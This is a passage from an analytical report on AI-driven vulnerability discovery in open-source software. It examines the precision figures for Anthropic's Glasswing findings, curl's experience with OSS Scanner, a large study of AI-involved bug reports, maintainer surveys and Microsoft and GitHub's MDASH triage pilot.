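Some candidates are sent straight to the maintainers without the second step. Anthropic said in May that it did this when maintainers asked, and that it had sent 1,129 such reports.

The best-known figure, that 90.6% of assessed candidates were real, comes from the second step. By May the model had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 open-source candidates as high or critical severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and found 1,587 to be real. The outside firms did almost all of these assessments, and Anthropic did the rest.

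### What the 90.6% leaves out

The other 4,450 candidates in the top two classes had no verdict yet, and neither did the great majority of the nearly 17,000 that the model had rated lower. Anthropic extrapolated from the firms' results to estimate that the search would yield nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. This estimate is reliable only if the unassessed candidates resemble the assessed ones. They may not, since reviewers could easily have started with findings in well-known projects or those that were easiest to reproduce.

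The rate has held up as the sample has grown. Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard, updated on 2 November, lists the following totals, this time for every severity and for several Claude models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 |

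The confirmed share is now 94.2%, but the firms have still reviewed only one candidate in six.

The last two rows matter more to a maintainer, because 63% of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent had never been through the check behind the 94.2% figure. A maintainer who receives one of these reports can't assume a 94% chance that it is real without first finding out whether it was checked. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that a human researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed each finding that the company reports. By November, a minority of the reported findings had been reviewed and confirmed this way, although some of the projects had asked for unreviewed findings.

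The firms' count of real flaws is also generous. It includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because they lie outside the project's threat model. Anthropic explains that the firms give their verdict before the maintainers have seen the report, so nobody yet knows what the maintainers will think. It advises readers to treat the number of true positives as only one indication of impact, and considers the number of patches more reliable, although patches are slow to arrive.

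The severity ratings were confirmed less often. The reviewers agreed that 1,094 of the 1,752 (62.4%) were high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, and is openly sceptical of the project, but these ratings come from Anthropic's own records.

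Finally, a precision figure doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed. Mythos apparently missed two in curl. Anthropic evidently expects some misses. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that repeat scans in the company's OSS Scanner service look for problems that earlier scans missed as well as new ones.

The closest figure to recall, the share of existing flaws that a model finds, comes from CyberGym, an academic benchmark built from known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that language models found under 20% of these vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The share could be much lower in real projects, which also contain flaws that no human or tool has found.

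### Duplicates from a single sender

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. By November it had marked more than 1,650 of the 7,349 entries as duplicates, up from two in September, and had withdrawn another 419. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity attributes the jump in duplicates to Anthropic holding its findings for so long that other people found and fixed the flaws first.

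According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), however, "duplicate" in the ledger means that a finding turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The company discovered many such pairs among reports it had already sent, and lowered three of its published totals as a result. If this explanation is correct, more than a fifth of the ledger consisted of Anthropic's own repeats. The duplicates on the kernel's list came from people who couldn't see each other's reports, whereas Anthropic had all the findings in its own records and still did not notice at first that many were the same.

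Many copies of the agent run at once, and one mistake in a shared function can cause crashes in a dozen places. Each crash looks like a separate flaw until somebody traces it to that mistake, even if each copy was given a different file to read. Anthropic defines a candidate as a "distinct" crash or hypothesis, but several candidates can come from the same flaw, so the 37,966 candidates are not necessarily 37,966 flaws.

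Garrity is right about the problem with delay, on a smaller scale. In September he found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. With thousands of confirmed findings still unreported, there will surely be more.

### How much outsiders can check

In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the published data fishy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). Anthropic was announcing a great many vulnerabilities, almost none had a patch, and the company was asking people to trust it about the details.

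Publishing the details would help attackers. The ledger partly solves this problem. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash. When the disclosure period ends, the company publishes the description, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash appeared.

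This would expose a company that invented findings after the fact or quietly rewrote them. It doesn't show that a flaw is real. It is also weak evidence of who found it first, because the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash went online. Garrity also found that the ledger and the dashboard didn't match. In September, the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, while the ledger listed 202 as fixed.

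What maintainers have published themselves is better evidence. By November the dashboard linked Anthropic's findings to 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on GitHub, and some findings had both. Readers can look up the public ones without relying on Anthropic's word. These include a complete bypass of the login system in the chat server Rocket.Chat and a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an outsider run code on the machine.

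### Deadlines and pace

Anthropic's policy addresses several complaints that FFmpeg's developers had made about Google. The company labels reports that come from AI, includes a candidate patch where it has one, and tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. Several maintainers have asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, however, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if the severity is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, down from 90. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If maintainers haven't replied within 15 days, Anthropic will turn to an outside coordinator.

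In May the company said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high or critical flaw found by Mythos, well under 30 days. But they had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws by then, so the average reflects the quicker fixes. A volunteer with a long queue may need far more than a month. The argument for a shorter deadline, as with the kernel and PHP, is that other people with similar tools may find the flaw in the meantime.

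OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched in October, sends the model's findings immediately to projects that enrol, without human review. According to Pogorelec, there is no compulsory deadline unless Anthropic later validates the finding. Maintainers who volunteer therefore check the findings themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the scanner for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

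### Firefox and wolfSSL

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the easiest experience of any open-source project with findings on this scale. Its work with Anthropic started with Claude Opus 4.6 and led to fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148. Mozilla wrote in March 2026 that the reports came with minimal test cases, which are files containing little beyond what is needed to make the browser fail. Its security team could reproduce each problem quickly, and engineers started merging fixes within hours. Anthropic reports that Mozilla then used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as in Firefox 148.

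A minimal test case saves time at every stage. An engineer can see the failure at once, look for the cause with little irrelevant input to sort through, and rerun the test to check the patch. The project can also add it to its automated tests to catch the bug if a later change brings it back.

Mozilla also employs people to fix Firefox. That probably explains as much as the test cases do, since a volunteer project with perfect reports would still need somebody to write 271 fixes. The 271 figure includes only successes, so we can't calculate precision without knowing how many findings Mozilla rejected.

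The cryptography library wolfSSL was a harder target than most. In *How Claude Mythos Preview helped harden wolfSSL*, the company behind it says it tested about two million lines of code with fuzzing, static analysis, outside audits and its own AI tools, and was already spending thousands of dollars a month on tests with Claude Opus and other models. Mythos Preview still found flaws that led to eight CVE records and a new release. One of them let an attacker forge a certificate and put up a fake bank website that the user's software would accept as genuine.

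Lbath and colleagues give wolfSSL's confirmed share as 97%, the highest of any project in their comparison. They take the figure from a post about Anthropic's new open-source initiative that wolfSSL published in October, the month OSS Scanner started.

### Why 91% and 11% can describe similar reports

By the spring of 2026, several systems had precision figures above 90%. The figures below come from the survey by Lbath and colleagues and the sources above. In the XBOW row, "genuine" means that the bounty programmes that received the reports judged them genuine.

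| Findings | Who judged | What counted as correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, rated high or critical (1,752) | Hired firms, a few by Anthropic | Real, including duplicates and "won't fix" | 90.6% |
| Aikido Attack, a commercial agent | A security firm | Confirmed | 96% |
| OSS Scanner, early version (97) | Penetration testers | Real, including duplicates | 99% |
| The same 97 | Penetration testers | Met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure | 88% |
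| XBOW on HackerOne (886) | Bounty programmes | Genuine | 72% |
| Reports to wolfSSL | wolfSSL | Confirmed | 97% |
| OSS Scanner at curl (45) | curl | A vulnerability | 11% |
| The same 45 | curl | A real problem of any kind | 91% |

Most of the gap between the Mythos and curl figures comes from how each defines "correct". Anthropic's figure counts real flaws outside a project's threat model as true positives, and a hired firm could well have put many of the 36 findings that curl's maintainers called "just a bug" in that category. If it had put all 36 there, the batch would have scored 91%, almost exactly the figure for Mythos. The two figures are therefore compatible, and the reports behind them may be quite similar.

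Who judges a report matters because that definition leaves room for opinion. A firm hired by Anthropic can reproduce a crash and read the documentation, but it doesn't know how people use the software and won't have to write the advisory. The shares in the table range from 88% to 99% when hired reviewers judged the reports, and from 11% to 97% when the recipients did. I don't take this as a sign that the firms are careless, since they have a narrower question with a clearer answer.

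Nobody at Anthropic or the firms reviewed curl's batch before sending it, but a review would have made little difference to the acceptance rate. If a firm had correctly removed the four findings that described no real problem, curl would have accepted five of 41 reports (12%) instead of five of 45 (11%). A filter on severity would have changed far more. Anthropic's 90.6% covers only findings that the model rated high or critical. The model rated none of curl's findings that high, so the same rule would have removed all 45, including the five real vulnerabilities.

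Earlier AI searches and the stricter bar that Stenberg mentions probably lowered curl's share, but wolfSSL had also been tested extensively, so heavy searching can't be the whole explanation. A likelier explanation is that the two libraries' code serves different purposes. A cryptography library is meant to check signatures and certificates, so a failure to do so is hard to dispute as a vulnerability. Seven of the 13 CVE records for wolfSSL that Anthropic lists concern certificates, forged or unchecked signatures, or weakened encryption. Strangers also supply most of the data such a library handles, whereas many of curl's inputs are options that the application's own developer chooses. A mistake that only the developer can trigger is usually a bug rather than a vulnerability.

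So a maintainer can't assume that a vendor's 90% will hold for the reports they receive. The early test of OSS Scanner covered 48 projects and produced one invalid finding in 97, and curl's maintainers could not have predicted their batch from that result. Anthropic had warned that the reports might overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong. Projects that enrol can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate a flaw. It would be useful to know how far curl's 11% rises with such guidance.

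### Openly available models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission, so restrictions like those on Mythos Preview don't apply. For a while, such models lagged well behind at finding vulnerabilities. In April 2026, Google's Chrome team confirmed vulnerabilities reported by an agent built on the open model Kimi K2.5. By October, an open model had a precision figure in the same range as Anthropic's. Lbath and colleagues cite *How much does the harness matter, and for whom?*, by Galea Curmi and Wilde, in which 94.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports about a production codebase proved true. The harness used for this result, meaning the software that gives the model tools and instructions, is also public.

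The same month, the security company Tenzai announced that an open-weight model had powered the top-ranked operation in HackerOne's vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports without paying for them. Lbath and colleagues estimate that, among the systems they surveyed, the first open-weight agent to reach roughly 90% precision without human help came about 14 months after the first agent of any kind to do so. They treat that as an upper limit because it is based on the first documented use on real software, not the model's release date.

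The DeepSeek figure comes from a single codebase, and precision is the easier half of the comparison because a model can reach 95% by reporting only obvious flaws. Lbath and colleagues have a separate category for systems that maintain expert precision on code that specialists and fuzzers had examined for years, and so far only Mythos Preview, a restricted model, has reached it. wolfSSL's experience suggests that the distinction is real, since the other models it was paying for had searched the same code and missed what Mythos found.

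For maintainers, though, the share of reports worth reading depends on precision. Anyone with a free model and a public harness can now send reports about as reliable as those from a laboratory with a restricted model, provided that they also run the checks.

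## What studies across many projects find

The best-known cases come from projects whose maintainers write and speak about their troubles, and experiences at other projects may differ greatly. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an essay by six authors for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. The essay notes that figures for open source as a whole are hard to collect because each project governs itself.

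In November 2026 Liu and colleagues published the first large study of AI in individual bug reports. It covers 120,918 reports to 101 projects between January 2024 and September 2026.

### Choosing and labelling the reports

The team listed the 100 projects with the most stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, for each of eight programming languages. It kept those with 500 to 4,000 issues over the period, drew 100 at random from the 376 that qualified, and added the Linux kernel. An issue is an entry in a project's public tracker, such as a bug report, a feature request or a question.

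The study leaves out reports sent privately, such as those to HackerOne or the kernel's security list. It also counts a report as "valid" if maintainers confirmed a bug of any kind. By that standard, 91% of curl's batch from OSS Scanner would have been valid, rather than 11%.

A language model, GLM 5.3, labelled the reports according to written definitions. A second model then labelled them all again, and three reviewers settled the cases where the two disagreed. The reviewers also checked 500 reports to see whether the first model could tell bug reports from other issues, and agreed with every label. If both models misread a discussion in the same way, the error probably went unnoticed.

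The labels separate four kinds of report.

| Label | Meaning | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered | An AI tool noticed the problem first | 396 |
| AI-assisted | A person met the problem and used AI to help with the report | 2,508 |
| Suspected | A maintainer suspected AI use, but nobody confirmed it | 96 |
| Other | No AI use, or none that anyone mentioned | 117,918 |

The first three groups, 3,000 reports in all, are the "AI-involved" reports. Their share of all bug reports rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 1.9% in 2025 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, reaching 11.1% in September. The total number of bug reports stayed roughly the same, so people seem mostly to have used AI for reports they would have sent anyway. At curl, by contrast, the number of security reports more than doubled in 2025 and then doubled again.

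AI-discovered reports grew fastest, from one in 2024 to 23 in 2025 and 372 in the first nine months of 2026. Just over half of these reports came from an AI tool reading source code. About 70% of AI-assisted reports came from people who encountered a problem while using the software normally, much like reports made without AI.

### Comparing like with like

Among the reports on which maintainers reached a verdict, they had confirmed 61.00% of those involving AI and 51.28% of the others. The gap may only reflect which projects receive AI-involved reports, so it does not show that AI improves bug reports.

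Suppose project A confirms 80% of its reports and project B confirms 40%, whether or not the reporter used AI. If AI users send 50 reports to each project, maintainers confirm 60 of the 100, or 60%. If other people send 100 reports to A and 300 to B, maintainers confirm 200 of the 400, or 50%. AI use then appears to raise the confirmation rate by ten percentage points, although it makes no difference in either project.

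Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing AI-involved reports only with other reports to the same project in the same quarter. Let $n_g$ be the number of AI-involved reports in one such group, $a_g$ the share of them that are valid, and $b_g$ the valid share of the other reports. The adjusted difference is the average gap, with more weight on groups that contain more AI-involved reports:

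$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_g n_g\,(a_g - b_g)}{\sum_g n_g}$$

With this method, the lead of almost ten points becomes a deficit of 0.37 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The method can't correct for differences between reporters within a project. AI users might be more experienced than other reporters or look for different kinds of bugs.

### More complete, but no more valid

In this study, a complete report contains a summary, the affected component, the conditions that trigger the problem, steps to reproduce it, what happened, what should have happened, and details of the reporter's system. Half of the AI-involved reports described all seven concretely enough for a maintainer to investigate, compared with about a third of the others. After adjustment, the gap was 8.72 percentage points.

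About a quarter of the AI-involved reports still lacked adequate steps to reproduce the problem. A chatbot can polish a short note, but it can't reliably describe what the reporter did unless the reporter mentions it. The AI-involved reports were also longer than other reports, with a median of 2,573 characters compared with 1,636, so long reports aren't unique to curl.

The extra detail did not make the reports significantly more or less valid. With undecided reports included, the valid share of AI-involved reports was 1.58 percentage points lower than for other reports after adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.83 points lower to 1.17 points higher. A large average difference in either direction is therefore unlikely. But 84% of the AI-involved reports were AI-assisted, so the result mostly describes reports from people who ran into a problem themselves and asked a model for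 help.

The reasons for rejection did differ. Among rejected reports, incorrect technical claims were 4.62 percentage points more common when AI was involved and 14.44 points more common when AI had discovered the supposed bug. Rejected AI-assisted reports more often described a failure that maintainers couldn't reproduce.

One rejected report went to Browser-use, a tool that lets AI agents operate a web browser. It listed ten findings from an AI scanner, which had supposedly removed 23.1% of its results as false positives. One "validated" attack required the attacker to control the web address from which the program downloads templates. Someone from the project replied that the address is fixed in the code.

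A report to the encryption library OpenSSL had a better outcome. Claude had noticed an error in a check for missing keys. According to the comment beside it, the code should stop if either of two inputs was missing, but it continued if either was present. The reporter admitted not being an expert on that type of processor, explained the mismatch in a few sentences and mentioned Claude. The maintainer apologised for copying the mistake from another file and promised a fix and a test. Anyone could check this claim by reading a few lines of code, whereas the attack on Browser-use depended on an assumption about what the attacker could control.

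### Most AI-discovered reports get no verdict

The results look quite different when the three kinds of AI involvement are separate. These figures are unadjusted.

| Label | Valid | Invalid | Undecided | Valid share of decided reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered | 25.51% | 12.12% | 62.37% | 67.79% |
| AI-assisted | 32.46% | 20.57% | 46.97% | 61.20% |
| Suspected | 22.92% | 36.46% | 40.62% | 38.60% |
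| Other | 29.24% | 27.78% | 42.98% | 51.28% |

After adjustment, AI-discovered reports had a valid share 10.92 percentage points lower than other reports. Much of this gap comes from reports without a verdict, which lower the valid share just as rejections do. The invalid share of AI-discovered reports was not significantly higher, and among reports with a verdict, their valid share was not significantly lower.

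Maintainers confirmed 101 of the 396 AI-discovered reports, rejected 48 and left 247 undecided. The share of valid reports could range from 26%, if none of the undecided reports described a real bug, to 88%, if all of them did.

Fewer than one in five of these reports received a reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers have little reason to investigate a possible bug that has affected no user, especially if no active reporter can answer questions about it. This fits Valsorda's observation that maintainers may ignore ordinary bug reports. An AI-discovered report on a public tracker may therefore take little of a maintainer's time, but a real bug can then go unfixed.

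Of the 160 AI-discovered reports that closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no follow-up comments. Some of the undecided reports, even those without comments, may still have been read and led to a fix, because GitHub can close an issue automatically when a maintainer merges a change that fixes it.

Maintainers took 0.46 more actions, such as running tests, reading code or asking for information, on each AI-assisted report than on comparable reports without AI. The average for reports without AI was two. Maintainers asked more questions even though the AI-assisted reports were more complete, perhaps because they had to separate what the reporter had seen from unverified model output.

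The undecided share of AI-involved reports rose from 43.15% for reports from 2024 to 52.19% for those sent between January and September 2026. Part of the increase may be because maintainers had less than a month to answer the latest reports before the data was collected on 24 October.

This growth makes the study's most encouraging result harder to interpret. Among decided AI-involved reports, the valid share rose by 4.89 percentage points per quarter after adjustment for project and type of AI involvement. But the share could also rise if maintainers stopped answering bad reports. For example, if they confirm 30 of 100 reports and reject 27, the valid share is 53%. If they are too busy to reject nine of those 27, the share rises to 62.5% even though the reports are no better.

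But a rise of 4.89 points per quarter is almost 50 points over ten quarters, so unanswered reports probably explain only part of the rise. The improvement is also consistent with the decline of slop at curl. Liu and colleagues don't give the corresponding trend for reports made without AI, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with better models.

### Using AI to reproduce a failure

The team also used a statistical model of 68,773 reports with a verdict to study what reporters had used AI for. The model accounts for the project, the quarter, the type of AI involvement, how the bug was found and how complete the report was, and its results are odds ratios.

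Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. Reports for which AI had helped to reproduce or test the failure had an odds ratio of 2.25, meaning that their odds of being valid were 2.25 times as high as those of similar reports without such help. For a report with an even chance of being valid, that would raise the chance to

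$$\frac{2.25}{1 + 2.25} \approx 69\%$$

The last column of the next table applies the same calculation to the other uses of AI.

| What AI helped with | Odds ratio | 95% interval | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing or testing the failure | 2.25 | 1.16 to 4.38 | 69% |
| Diagnosing the problem | 1.42 | 1.07 to 1.87 | 59% |
| Suggesting a fix | 1.36 | 1.02 to 1.82 | 58% |
| Writing the report | 1.05 | 0.78 to 1.41 | 51% |
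| Looking up information | 0.93 | 0.72 to 1.20 | 48% |
| Help with debugging | 0.66 | 0.39 to 1.12 | 40% |

Only the first two results remain significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The size of the first is quite uncertain, since its interval is consistent with an increase from a 50% chance to anywhere between 54% and 81%. It also concerns one of the less common uses of AI, reproduction or testing. Among AI-assisted reports whose use of AI was clear, 12.7% involved reproduction or testing, 32.9% writing and 55.7% diagnosis.

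These figures don't prove that AI made the reports better. Someone who tries to reproduce an imaginary bug will usually fail, and may then decide not to send the report. This filtering would make the reports that arrive more reliable even if the model contributed nothing to their accuracy. It would still be a good reason for maintainers to ask for a reproducer.

But AI-generated reproducers were rejected more often than others, at 23.53% against 5.14%. The first figure represents only eight of 34 reproducers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 40%, though even 12% is above the rate for other reproducers. The team counted only reproducers that somebody had explicitly described as AI-generated, and that label may have made maintainers more suspicious.

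The two findings are compatible, because a real bug can come with a faulty script. It can also come with a faulty explanation or patch. In reports they confirmed as valid, whether or not AI was used, maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes. A patch can still save work, but the maintainer has to check it separately from the bug.

### Why duplicates barely show up

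Liu and colleagues found that maintainers searched for or mentioned duplicates 0.11 times per AI-involved report and 0.13 times per other report, and the adjusted difference was zero. Some individual projects do report a problem with duplicates. Tarreau was seeing them every day on the kernel's private list, and Stenberg lists them among curl's problems in his October slides.

The main reason is probably that the study covers public trackers, where a finder can search earlier reports before sending a new one. The sample includes the kernel only through its public bug tracker, which the team excluded from this comparison because it doesn't clearly show who is a maintainer.

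There were also too few AI-discovered reports for many of them to describe the same bug. The 372 from 2026 average fewer than four per project over nine months, while the kernel's security list received more than that in a day.

The measure could also miss duplicates. It counts how often maintainers addressed whether a report was a duplicate, which they don't do for reports they never open. The rejection figures don't show how many duplicates there were either, because the study puts duplicates in an "others" category with incomplete reports and already-fixed bugs.

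These results don't contradict the accounts from private lists. They also offer little evidence that curl and the kernel will get fewer duplicates by making reports public, because those projects attract far more AI searches for vulnerabilities than a typical project in the sample.

### AI use that nobody mentions

A report counts as AI-involved only if someone mentioned or suspected AI use. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025), an earlier study of GitHub projects, has the same limitation because it draws on 1,292 explicit mentions. By April 2026, almost every report to curl showed signs of AI use, although reporters seldom named their tools. If people who file ordinary bug reports are even roughly as reticent, the true share of reports involving AI in the third quarter was well above 8.3%. Some of the rise since 2024 could also come from people becoming more open about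 using AI.

Hidden AI use also shrinks the measured differences between the groups, because some AI-written reports are counted as "other". If hidden use had been as common as open use in that quarter, about 9% of the "other" reports would have involved AI, and a real difference of ten points would appear as about nine. If hidden use had been five times as common, the same difference would appear as five or six points, so widespread hidden use could hide a large effect.

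This calculation assumes that people who hide their AI use send reports of the same quality as those who admit it, but they may well send worse ones. In the suspected group, 38.60% of the decided reports were valid, the lowest share of any group. However, maintainers are probably more likely to voice a suspicion when a report is bad, and the difference from other reports was not significant after adjustment.

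### Fifty-three reports under the team's own rules

Liu and colleagues turned their findings into three rules for people who report bugs with the help of AI:

- **Make the failure reproducible.** Name the affected component and the exact version, and give the smallest input that triggers the failure, the command to run, and the expected and actual results.
- **Verify what the AI produced.** Run its tests on the affected version, check its claims against the code and documentation, and label anything unconfirmed as a hypothesis.
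- **Take responsibility for the report.** Disclose how AI contributed. If an AI agent found the bug, keep the report as a draft until a person has checked the main claim, approved it and agreed to answer questions.

The team then followed these rules for 53 bugs it had found by fuzzing with AI. Before submitting each report, the senders reran the reproducer on the latest version. Colleagues checked whether the fuzz harness had misused the library.

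Maintainers accepted 37 of the 53 reports (69.81%) and rejected two. The other 14 had no clear verdict when the team wrote up the results. One of the rejected reports described a weakness that the maintainers didn't think was worth fixing. The other concerned failures that occurred only when error-detecting tools such as AddressSanitizer were switched on.

The study compares the 69.81% for fuzzing reports with the 25.51% for AI-discovered reports in general, but the two kinds of report start very differently. A fuzzing report starts from an observed program failure, while most of the AI-discovered reports whose origin is known started with a model reading code. Only about 17 of the 396 AI-discovered reports came from fuzzing.

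A fairer comparison is with all the fuzzing reports in the study, with or without AI. Maintainers confirmed 72.65% of those that received a verdict, compared with 37 of 39 (94.87%) for the team's own reports. The team's rate is still clearly higher, but the team had no control group of similar bugs reported without the rules. Its members also specialize in fuzzing, and an ordinary user following the same rules might do worse.

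All 53 reports disclosed the use of AI, and maintainers still reached a verdict on 74% of them, about twice the share for AI-discovered reports in general. Disclosure therefore doesn't prevent a report from getting an answer if it contains a working reproducer and a person takes responsibility for it. Reporters who honestly disclosed AI use on curl's earlier form had to answer extra questions and got little in return, whereas these reporters had already done the checks that a maintainer would ask about.

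### What maintainers told the Linux Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Linux kernel and many other projects, published a survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers in October 2026. It covered AI in software development generally, including how much time AI saves, how it affects the number and quality of contributions, and what rules projects have. In the best-known result, respondents estimated that 25% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) they received were low-quality "AI slop", or 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors.

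The 25% figure is for pull requests and does not directly measure vulnerability reports. The two can differ greatly even within one project. In 2025, curl received a flood of slop security reports but no comparable increase in slop pull requests. The figure is also an estimate by 111 respondents rather than a count, as Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report That Estimates 25% of PRs Are AI*. The summary in the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026) omits that qualification and states that one in four incoming pull requests is slop.

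The Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its newsletters and social media and through partners such as Red Hat, which sponsored the survey, so they were not a random sample. The invitation, *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, offered a discount on the foundation's courses and exams for taking the 15-to-20-minute survey. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to take it, and volunteers with no connection to the foundation or its partners were less likely to hear of it.

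The survey is useful mainly for showing how maintainers see their work. Across all projects, 59% of maintainers reported more contributions since generative AI became common. In large projects, 69% reported more contributions and 64% said reviews took longer. Carter, in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, writes that reviewers increasingly see submissions that look clean at first but lack proper testing or don't fit the rest of the project. Maintainers who handle security reports describe much the same problem.

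Burnout was the top concern among maintainers of large projects, at 63%, followed by the quality of contributions at 60%. The whole survey included only 234 people, so the gap represents at most seven of them and the order of the two concerns means little. It is clearer that most of these maintainers worry about each.

Of the 119 people who answered a question about their project's AI policy, 35% said it had a formal policy permitting AI use, 10% said it banned AI contributions, 23% said it was planning a policy, and 32% said it had no policy and no plans for one. About a quarter of projects had no way to check AI-assisted contributions.

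Contributors described their own practices more favourably. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that six in ten said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submission, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. These answers are hard to reconcile with a slop rate of 25%, unless a minority sends most of the slop or contributors overstate their care. The people who send slop may also be the least likely to answer a Linux Foundation survey.

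About one in five contributors said they never mention their AI use, which supports the suspicion that Liu and colleagues missed much of it. In a survey of contributors to cloud software, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026) found that over half wanted AI help disclosed in every case, and another 20% wanted it disclosed in some cases.

The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports on a separate survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. It puts the extra work from scanning tools' false positives at 30%. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes the respondents' reasons for postponing fixes. The most common were the risk of breaking something (28%) and lack of time (22%). More accurate reports would save some time, but they wouldn't make an update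 less likely to break the software that depends on it.

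## Using AI to sort findings before a maintainer reads them

A project has little control over how many people search its code. Evans (2026) reports in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that more projects on GitHub are opening a private channel for vulnerability reports and that researchers are using it on a record scale. But more sorting can happen before a maintainer studies any report closely. A sender can sort findings before reporting them, as Anthropic does when it hires firms to check its candidate vulnerabilities. A project can also use a bot to examine each new report when it arrives.

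### Thousands of findings and 99 reports

In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, published the results of a trial in which the sender sorted AI findings before reporting them. Wolf and Cochran (2026) write in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the AI produced thousands of raw findings. After these were checked, 99 went to the maintainers of six open-source projects as private reports.

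The findings came from a Microsoft system codenamed MDASH. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* describes more than 100 agents that use several leading models to find, validate and fix flaws. Several members of the team behind MDASH came from Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026).

The Taiwanese news article *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026) describes a trial by Microsoft and GitHub. Microsoft's security model, MAI Cyber, did the first scan. GitHub Security Lab, a team of security researchers, then removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out a specific fix for each problem they confirmed. The maintainers received a private report only after these steps.

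The six projects were AutoGPT (an AI agent platform), Caddy (a web server), Express (a web application framework), FastMCP (a library that connects language models to tools), ImageMagick (image processing software) and Netty (a networking framework for Java). By 15 November, their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of those fixes were in an official release.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most one raw finding in twenty became a report. Some of the rest were repeats, and the researchers may have left out others because they were too minor, so an unreported finding wasn't necessarily false.

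Maintainers presumably accepted the 55 flaws they fixed as real, and some of the other 44 were probably real but still waiting for a fix. The share they accept could therefore end up anywhere between 56% and 100%. As of mid-November, 41 of the 55 fixes weren't yet in a release that users could install.

The manual checks took about two days per project on average. That works out to about an hour for each of the 99 reports if two days was the whole team's time (12 working days in total), or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers spent two days on every project (84 working days). An ImageMagick maintainer told the pilot's organisers that reading and understanding a security report normally takes 30 minutes to an hour before work on a fix can start. So the pilot may not have reduced the total amount of work, but it moved much of it from volunteers to people Microsoft pays.

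The projects were also better prepared than most. All six came from the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, which gives projects money and connects their maintainers with GitHub's security experts. One round of the fund invested more than $500,000 in 50 projects, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. A volunteer without funding or a contact at GitHub might have fixed far fewer than 55 flaws in the same time.

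FORGE Lab has also used MDASH on the Linux kernel. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, counts 59 reports to the kernel's developers, 38 merged fixes and 33 CVE records. The fix share is 64%, slightly above the pilot's, in a project that receives many other reports.

### Sending the fix along with the report

A Netty maintainer who took part in the pilot said the bottleneck had shifted from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them, which depends on how much time the maintainers have.

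OpenAI's Patch the Planet starts from the same problem. OpenAI founded it with the security firm Trail of Bits and works on it with HackerOne and the security company Calif. According to *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*, the project offers maintainers free security consulting, including help finding and patching flaws. In the MDASH pilot, researchers finished their checks before sending a report with a suggested fix. Consultants who work with a project can also ask its maintainers what they consider a vulnerability before writing a report. That should prevent some of the disputes that curl has with its reporters, but it takes more expert time per project and would be hard to extend to thousands of projects.

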